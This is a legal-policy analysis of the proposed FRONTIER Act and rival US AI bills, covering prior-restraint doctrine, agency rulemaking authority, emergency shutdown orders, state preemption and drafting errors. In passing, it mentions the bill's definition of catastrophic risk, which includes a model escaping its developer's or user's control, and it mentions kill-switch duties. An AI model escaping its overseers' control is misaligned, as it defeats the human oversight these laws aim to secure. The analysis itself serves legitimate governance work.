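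The theory is coherent, but it works only if state and federal law actually conflict. A developer that corrects a biased hiring tool and explains the correction deceives nobody, so it could obey both laws. Colorado's replacement law imposes no duty to prevent disparities, and a law that requires developers to publish accurate safety documents hardly forces them to deceive anyone. A formal policy statement from the FTC would also add little, because it would not bind states, and since *Loper Bright* judges do not have to accept the FTC's reading of its own statute.

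Congress can preempt state law directly, and the FRONTIER Act would do so for certain duties of developers.

### Approval before release as a prior restraint

Even if a statute clearly required approval before release, a developer could argue that the requirement is a prior restraint, which stops speech in advance rather than punishing it afterwards. Courts presume prior restraints unconstitutional.

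People use language models to write, and the Constitution protects readers as well as writers. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda through the mail. Preston Byrne, a lawyer quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, contends that a model's user is both speaker and listener, so controlling how people use models regulates expression. Mark and Scher, who favor approval requirements, accept part of this argument. They expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model, much as *Citizens United* protected spending that amplifies speech, but they doubt that a model has speech rights of its own.

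The government would answer that it is licensing what a machine can do. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans communicate ideas among architects and engineers but still have to show working fire exits. Like LawAI, they distinguish model weights, which they see as instructions to a computer, from the training algorithms that researchers write, teach and discuss. They cite *Bernstein*, a 1990s encryption case in which the Ninth Circuit protected source code but declined to extend its reasoning to code that only machines read. They acknowledge the objection that a language model's function is to produce language, and that nobody can neatly separate the function from the language.

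That reply is strongest against a license that depends on a model's output about politics or history, and much weaker against one that depends on whether a model can break into a power grid. In a 2001 case about software for copying DVDs, a federal appeals court held that code can be both expressive and functional, and let the government regulate what the code does.

The government would also invoke national security, but that argument has a poor record in cases about publications. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher say the resulting standard requires a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, and they expect courts to apply it to a system for classifying AI research. Few predictions about a model's future misuse would meet that standard. They think courts would review a model approval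 system more leniently, as they do licensing schemes with procedural safeguards. The unanimous TikTok ruling also helps the case for such a system, since it shows that the justices give national security considerable weight when a law isn't aimed at a message.

Drafters can improve those odds by including procedural safeguards. The leading case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), concerned a board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that the censor must decide within a short, fixed time and go to court itself to defend a refusal, and that the court must rule promptly. In 2002 the Court required less of a city's permit system for park events because officials did not consider what speakers would say, but it still required clear standards for their decisions.

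An AI statute could list the abilities that justify a refusal, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help, and forbid officials from considering a model's opinions. It could also set a deadline, require written reasons, exempt research papers, and put the burden of proof on the government in court. Mark and Scher add that it should specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, so that courts can tell when due process applies.

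These protections have a drawback. Censors could watch a film in two hours, but testing a frontier model takes weeks. If a missed deadline meant automatic approval, an understaffed agency could let through a dangerous model. Automatic refusal would make the statute much more like the film board's.

Existing export law does badly by this standard. Export orders are hard to challenge because they are exempt from ordinary review, but that exemption would count against them in a free speech case, because people whose speech is restrained must have quick access to a judge. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit objected to encryption licensing partly because it lacked deadlines and court review. The court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent. Commerce published no criteria for its June order against Anthropic.

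A court victory for a developer might not give AI companies more freedom. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi newsletter, predicts that if courts protected every use of an existing model, the government would stop companies from training powerful models or restrict who could obtain them. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who wants to establish in court that using frontier AI is protected expression, favors regulating the companies rather than the models. A rule requiring a developer to secure its computers and submit to audits does not restrict any particular speech, although a duty to publish the audit could raise the same questions as the AB 2013 case.

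Congress cannot avoid the First Amendment by leaving the criteria to an agency. A judge would look for the same deadlines and standards in the agency's rule, and the developer could also argue that the agency had ignored important comments or misread its statute. Courts are especially hostile to open-ended official discretion in licensing cases. A phrase such as "unreasonable risk" would help Commerce defend its authority after *Loper Bright*, but it could hurt the department in a free speech challenge unless the statute or the rule defined it.

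## Statutory wording that protects agency rules

Careful drafting can answer some of these objections before anyone sues. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the most developed attempt at this for frontier models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23, 2026, seven weeks after they released the Great American AI Act draft. *Congress moves at tech pace* considered that fast for Congress on any subject. The 74-page bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) solves several problems that have defeated agency rules, but it also contains avoidable drafting mistakes.

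In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach the House floor in December, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress, and Trahan rewrote the bill. She published a summary of the new version on November 19 but had not released its text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lawyers can therefore test the wording of only the July version.

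### The power to write rules

Section 3 gives the rulemaking power to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and write rules for licensing verifiers, the outside organizations that would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate. A third rule, due by the same deadline, must specify when a change to a model or framework is large enough to trigger new duties. All three must go through notice and comment.

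Congress would name each subject, so these would be specific delegations in Hickman and Wildermuth's sense. A judge who accepted their approach would mostly ask whether a rule was reasonable. The wording also rules out the argument about general clauses that defeated the noncompete ban. A major questions challenge to a rule on one of the named subjects would be hard to win.

A developer could still argue that a particular rule exceeded Commerce's rulemaking authority. Suppose the Under Secretary required every framework to promise that the company would not release a model that scored above a set level on a bioweapons test. Commerce would call this a minimum requirement for frameworks. The developer would reply that under section 4 a framework explains how the company itself decides whether to release a model, so Congress left that decision to the company. It could add that the *Section-by-Section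 Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office calls the rulemaking authority "narrow". Judges give a sponsor's summary little weight, but the developer would have the better argument because the bill has no general rulemaking clause that Commerce could rely on instead.

The drafters also did not connect the fines to the framework rules. Section 4 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework covering a list of subjects, and it fines a company that "violates this section". It does not require the framework to meet the minimum requirements in the Under Secretary's rules. Trahan's office describes frameworks as "conforming to" those requirements, but the bill contains no such words. A company could therefore ignore the rules and argue that it had not violated section 4. A judge might reject that argument because Congress is unlikely to have ordered minimum requirements that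 bind nobody. Still, an agency should not have to rely on a judge to supply the missing words, particularly after *Loper Bright*. Adding "and meets the regulations prescribed under section 3(b)" to section 4 would fix the problem.

Opponents can still challenge the rules on procedure and reasoning, and the 180-day deadlines make those challenges a greater threat to the rules. White House review and public comment alone usually take about seven months. The Under Secretary could claim good cause for skipping advance comment, but judges have generally refused to accept a tight deadline alone as good cause.

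Commerce would most likely miss the deadlines. An agency normally keeps its power to act after missing a deadline, and a person injured by the delay can ask a court to order the agency to issue the rule. The deadlines would therefore protect mainly against an agency never starting a rule, as often happened at the Federal Aviation Administration. A 12-month deadline would do this nearly as well and would match the usual time from proposal to final rule.

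### Definitions and the computing threshold

The bill defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk, using the same casualty and damage figures as the state laws. The model must have given help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes lawful federal activity and information that anyone can find elsewhere.

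This wording helps against three constitutional claims because it gives companies a fair idea of what the law covers, gives the agency a principle to follow, and ties the law to what a model can do instead of the opinions it expresses. It does not settle what "foreseeable" and "material" mean. Congress could have told the Under Secretary to define them, and a court would then have accepted any reasonable definition. The bill delegates definitions only for "substantial" changes to models and "material" changes to frameworks, so judges would decide the rest.

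One definition treats a developer's precautions as "acceptable" if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a real standard, and a nondelegation claim against it would probably fail after *Consumers' Research*. But nobody can reliably estimate the benefits of a general-purpose model, or the chance that it kills 50 people. A company could therefore challenge almost any official conclusion about the balance as arbitrary, and a generous estimate of the benefits could justify almost any risk.

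The act would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary could raise this threshold but not lower it. This limit protects small developers and prevents a claim that the agency has expanded its own reach. However, it conflicts with the criteria for changing the threshold. The Under Secretary must aim to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and leave out the others, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms let a developer get the same abilities from less computing power, which is usually a reason to lower a threshold. If officials found that models trained with 10^25 operations had become dangerous, they could publish that finding, but only Congress could extend the act to those models.

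A later administration could use the same power to exempt nearly every developer. It would have to justify the new threshold against the criteria, take comments and wait 180 days after publishing the final rule, which is far more than Commerce did when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Even so, the power lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold, which is the change a hostile administration would want. Drafters could let the Under Secretary move the threshold both ways and require a finding, before any increase, that the models it would release from the act do not present catastrophic risk.

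### Duties that start without a rule

The best protection in the July bill is that several duties bind companies even if Commerce writes no rules or a court strikes its rules down. The bill defines a "large" developer as one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years, and a "very large" developer as one that has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

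| Duty | Who must comply | When it starts | What Commerce must do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new model | Every frontier developer | On enactment | Nothing |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | After one year | Nothing |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Large developers | After one year | Nothing |
| Register and pay a fee | Large developers | After one year | Prescribe a form and set the fee |
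| Report serious incidents within 72 hours | Every frontier developer | When Commerce opens a reporting channel, due in 180 days | Open the channel |
| Report risks from internal use every three months | Large developers | When Commerce opens a reporting channel, due in 180 days | Open the channel |
| Hire a licensed verifier | Very large developers | One year after the first license | License a verifier |

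A company that becomes large later gets at least 90 days to comply. Because these duties come from an act of Congress, a challenger would need a constitutional argument, probably about compelled speech. The outcome of xAI's suit over California's training data law would affect that argument more than anything in the FRONTIER Act would.

The yearly audit is a good model for a fallback because any competent outside auditor without a financial interest in the developer may carry it out, with no license required. But the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own framework. Licensed verifiers judge whether the framework is good enough, and the Under Secretary may license an applicant only after finding that "every element" of its plan is adequate to ensure acceptable precautions. A cautious official might conclude that nobody meets that test, and a hostile official could claim the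 same with little risk of being contradicted. Congress could require the yearly auditor to judge the framework's adequacy if Commerce has licensed no verifier within, say, 18 months.

The incident reporting requirement has a similar defect. A developer must submit reports "through the mechanism" that the Under Secretary sets up, so if there is no mechanism, the company can say it had nowhere to report. An email address in the statute would have been a better fallback. A developer must also tell law enforcement within 24 hours about an incident that threatens someone's life, and that duty doesn't depend on Commerce.

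The registration clause has the opposite defect. After a year, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a statement and paid a fee. If Commerce never prescribed a form, every large developer would arguably be breaking the law through no fault of its own. Courts would probably excuse them, and the penalty is only $10,000 a day, but a clause letting companies file by letter until a form exists would remove the problem.

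Even a good fallback duty needs someone to enforce it. The drafters partly anticipated that an administration might ignore the law, as the Trump administration did with the TikTok statute. A state attorney general who has opted in to the system could sue a developer for fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

However, state attorneys general could opt in only "pursuant to" the Under Secretary's regulations, which the bill permits but does not require. An administration that didn't want the act enforced could decline to write them. It could also sue a developer, which would pause any state suit over the same violations, and then settle cheaply. Congress could close the first gap by letting states opt in by written notice.

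Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, likes the licensing system because it does not fix one testing method in the statute, but wants the government to have more power to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill is weak on this point because no provision plainly requires a very large developer to make the changes its verifier recommends. The developer must tell the verifier within 14 days how it has responded or intends to respond to the recommendations, and the verifier then gives an opinion.

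Bullock wanted Congress to write that duty into the June draft. The July bill instead requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". That phrase appears in a list about licensing verifiers, so if Commerce read it as a power over developers and a developer objected, a court would probably reject Commerce's reading.

### Emergency orders

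Section 8 lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary may first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Before doing so, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger is too imminent for that. The order takes effect when the company receives it and lapses within 45 days. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lapses after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

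A developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must hand over the information he relied on and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But he also chooses the hearing officer and makes the decision, so this burden constrains him less than it would before an independent judge. After a final order, the developer can sue only in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The judge can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

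These provisions would prevent several of the disputes that followed the June 2026 export order. Challengers could not argue that Congress had given Commerce no power over hosted models, or seek a friendly judge in Texas. The developer would get reasons, a list of conditions for lifting the order, and ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review, which the export control statute denies. Congress would receive a copy within three days.

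Yet the act would not have put the June order before a judge, because courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on certain constitutional claims. If Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had issued a provisional order on June 12, Anthropic could have asked for a hearing by June 22 and might have waited until July 22 for a decision. He withdrew the actual order on June 30. The suit that Legion, Anthropic's customer, filed on June 23 would have failed for lack of jurisdiction. A Secretary could still impose a short order, get concessions from the company and withdraw it before any court became involved.

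The constitutional exception is also narrow, preserving only claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. A company arguing that the Secretary had used a valid law to punish its speech, as Anthropic argued about the Pentagon's designation, might fall outside it. A judge would probably still hear the case, because courts require very clear wording before they read a statute as barring constitutional claims. Congress could remove the doubt by preserving all constitutional claims.

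Free speech law generally expects a censor to go to court promptly, but section 8 leaves that to the developer. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft, which Anthropic shared with members of Congress, that would let Commerce stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. That design would be much safer against a prior restraint claim. It would also suit Anthropic, which has already had a model shut down on a Friday evening. But it would be slower, because although courts can issue emergency orders within hours, the judge would first have to understand the danger.

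Section 8's trigger for the emergency power is poorly drafted. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and it already defines a catastrophic risk as a risk. Under a literal reading, the Secretary would need to show only that a foreseeable risk exists today, even if any harm were years away. A developer would argue that "imminent" must mean that the harm is near. Because the bill does not let the Secretary define the term, a judge would choose between these readings and so determine the scope of the power. Defining the term as a risk of harm "within a short time, before other measures could prevent it" would make the developer's reading explicit.

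Section 8 also addresses Londoño's worry that an administration can punish an AI company with whatever tool it has available. The section would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so Commerce could no longer use an export letter for that purpose. A developer could sue over any restriction that bypassed the section.

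But the limit depends on the government's reason for acting. An official could restrict a model's export because a hostile country's intelligence service might use it, or ban its procurement because the company refused the Pentagon's terms, and deny that catastrophic risk was a reason. The court would have to decide whether that risk was a "substantial part" of the reason. The clause also leaves older powers untouched when a danger is serious but not imminent, so the limits would be tightest in the most urgent cases.

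Congress could undo the exclusivity by accident. On the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems after a serious incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law authorizes such action unless it "expressly refers" to section 8. If both bills passed, a developer would argue that the Homeland Security power was void, and the department would reply that one act of Congress cannot restrict another. The department would be right as a matter of constitutional law, but Congress could avoid the lawsuit by adding a reference to section 8 to the AI Kill Switch Act.

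### State laws in the July and November versions

Section 9 of the July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could keep laws that don't target developers, rules for companies that merely use AI, protections for minors, and rules for their own purchasing. The clause is narrower than the one in the June draft, which covered any law specifically regulating model development, and the exception for minors meets one of Bullock's main objections. But the June draft would have displaced state laws for only three years, while the July clause has no end date.

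The clause protects federal rules from a conflict with stricter state rules. It invites litigation over the word "new", which could describe obligations that a state adds after the federal act passes or obligations that go beyond the federal ones. California's SB 53 survives under the first reading but probably not under the second. Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law as targets, but it does so in a summary, not in the statute.

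The timing is a more serious problem because Section 9 would take effect on enactment, up to a year before the federal framework and audit duties. Section 9 would also stay in force if a court struck down those duties. Companies could therefore have no binding safety duties in these areas, temporarily or indefinitely.

Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's November summary changes the clause to "floor preemption", which would override only state laws that are less protective. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and require developers to disclose and audit any recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems largely build their own successors.

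A floor makes the fragility of the federal rules matter less, because a state with a stronger law loses nothing if a court cancels the federal rules. It would give companies less certainty, though. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident and the July bill gives them 72 hours, so California's deadline would be easy to classify as weaker. But many laws are stronger in one respect and weaker in another, and somebody would have to compare them. If the Under Secretary did this, an unfriendly one could declare any state law too weak. It would be simpler to keep every state law that a company can obey while also obeying the federal one.

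The floor also reduces support for the act. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January, four short of the 60 that most bills need, and President Trump would still have to sign the act. One drafting compromise would keep the July clause but apply it to each area only while the matching federal duty is in force. A company that got the federal audit rule struck down in court would then bring back the state audit laws, which might deter it from suing.

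### The office and the cross-references

The Under Secretary's post exists only in a definition, the 21st of 22, which says the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary. The June draft had a section establishing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* shows, and let the Secretary choose its director. It also authorized $100 million a year for the center for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The July bill authorizes no money. Its only new income is a registration fee, which may cover only the cost of running the registry.

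A new office with no budget would therefore have to write three national rules in six months, license verifiers, and read confidential incident reports from technically advanced companies. Commerce could lend it staff, but Congress would not require it to. The lack of money would also make the office's rules easier to challenge in court, because an agency that cannot hire experts will give thin answers to technical comments, and courts strike down rules for that.

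A challenger could also attack the appointment of the official who writes the rules. Under the Constitution, Congress may let a department head appoint "inferior" officers, but the President must nominate more senior officers and the Senate must confirm them. The challenger would argue that an official who writes the rules for a whole industry is too powerful to be inferior. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges appointed by the Commerce Secretary had too much power to be inferior officers, because no superior could review their decisions. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), it upheld the Health Secretary's appointment of a panel that decides which preventive care insurers must cover, because he could remove its members at will and review their recommendations.

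Commerce would probably win under *Braidwood*, since nothing in the bill protects the Under Secretary from dismissal. Adding a sentence that makes the rules subject to the Secretary's approval would strengthen its case but expose the rules to more political influence. Senate confirmation would remove the objection and put the nominee's views on the record, but it could also leave the post empty for months while the 180-day deadlines passed.

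The bill also refers to subsections (k), (l), (o), (p), (t) and (v) of section 2, which has numbered paragraphs and no subsections. Each letter's place in the alphabet matches the number of the definition it should refer to. For example, (l) is the twelfth letter and the twelfth definition is "frontier model", while (t) is the twentieth letter and the twentieth definition is "substantial modification". The drafters evidently numbered an older lettered list and forgot to update the references. A judge would see this and read the bill as they intended.

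The penalty clause for very large developers appears to contain the same kind of mistake. Its list of subsections whose violation brings a fine ends with (k), which lets state attorneys general opt in and imposes no duty on developers. The list omits (l), which contains the duty to keep assessment records for five years. Judges are much less willing to correct a typing error when the correction would create a penalty, so a developer that destroyed its records might escape a fine under that clause.

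### Approval before release, resident evaluators and shutdowns

Two rival proposals would delegate more power than Trahan's revised bill. Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* compares the three and describes Trahan's as setting no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

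An approval requirement in the statute is the only reliable way to give an agency that power, because courts would be unlikely to read it into a general instruction to test models. The requirement directly answers the challenge to the agency's authority, so opponents would turn to free speech claims and dispute the reasons for each refusal. It also makes the agency's capacity matter much more. Under the FRONTIER Act, an understaffed office would issue rules late, while under an approval system it would delay products or approve them without adequate review.

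The American AI Security Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, offers one answer to that problem. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Commerce would write the regulations and the National Security Agency would review each covered model for 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. This default makes the system much easier to defend if it is challenged as a restraint on speech, but it would also let a future administration end the reviews by not doing them.

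Placing evaluators inside companies would raise a Fourth Amendment question that the other bills mostly avoid. The government can inspect some closely regulated businesses without a warrant, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court said it had recognized only four such industries: liquor, guns, mining and car junkyards. A court might not add AI to the list. The SAFE AI Act's drafters could reduce the risk by defining what evaluators may see and letting a company contest a demand before a neutral official. The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers that the developer hires and lets in, though it also gives officials access to the verifiers' supporting materials.

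A power to limit the growth of AI capabilities would be the boldest delegation in any of these bills. If the statute named that power, a court could not say that Congress had failed to authorize it. But if Congress let the regulator choose how to measure capability, developers would attack the measure as arbitrary, and the justices who want to revive the nondelegation doctrine would have an attractive case in which to do so.

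According to Transformer, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. That gives officials time to hire and to build a record, unlike the FRONTIER Act's 180 days. But at the rate METR reports, AI time horizons would grow 32-fold in those 18 months. The delay is also politically awkward, because if the President signed the act in July 2027, the main duties would begin in January 2029, the month a new President takes office. The AI Diffusion Rule had a similar delay, and the next administration dropped the rule before anyone had to comply.

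The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability is a strong fallback because injured people can enforce it in court even if the administration opposes the act. But it applies only after someone has been hurt, and the threat of lawsuits may have little influence on a company that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it anyway.

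The AI Kill Switch Act has the weakest fallback of this group. It would direct the Department of Homeland Security to issue rules within 90 days requiring companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. If the department issued no rule, or a court struck it down, companies would apparently have no such duty. Congress could state the duty in the Act in one sentence and leave only the technical details to the department.

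### The main drafting choices

The biggest omission in the July FRONTIER Act is a review clause for ordinary rules. Challenges to emergency orders go to one court in Washington, but a challenge to the framework or licensing rules could start in any federal district court where a plaintiff has a plausible connection, including one in Texas. Because the bill sets no filing deadline, a startup founded in 2035 could sue over a rule from 2027 under *Corner Post*. The Clean Air Act avoids both problems by requiring challenges to nationwide rules to be filed in the D.C. Circuit, generally within 60 days, which also removes the trial court stage.

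The bill has no severability clause either. Courts usually presume that Congress wants the rest of a statute to survive when one part is struck down, so the omission matters less for the act's main duties than for section 9. If section 9 survived but the federal duties were struck down, states could be left unable to act with no federal duty in place.

Congress could extend the registration fee to fund the whole program. New York does something similar for its AI office, and in 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, which does not depend on yearly appropriations.

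| Drafting choice | July FRONTIER Act | Risk it reduces | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express grant naming each subject | Yes, but with no clear link from the framework rules to the fines | A court finds that the agency had no authority | The agency cannot act on dangers that Congress did not foresee |
| Defined terms | Yes, with numbers and listed harms, but a circular definition of "imminent" | Claims of vagueness, excessive delegation or control of speech | Numbers go out of date, and Commerce can only raise the threshold |
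| Fallback duties | Yes for frameworks, yearly audits and model reports, but not for incident reports or verifiers | The agency writes no rules or loses them in court | The duties stay general, and changing them takes a vote |
| Deadlines | 180 days for each main rule | A reluctant agency never starts | Hurried rules are easier to attack |
| Review clause | Only for emergency orders | Opponents choose a friendly court or sue years later | Later companies lose their chance to sue, and one court's mistake affects everyone |
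| Severability | None | One defect brings down sound provisions, or leaves state laws displaced with no federal duty in their place | Companies may not know which law applies during a lawsuit |
| Funding that lasts several years | None, apart from the registry fee | A hostile Congress starves the office, or a small staff writes badly reasoned rules | Congress gives up some yearly control, and fees make the industry pay for its own regulator |
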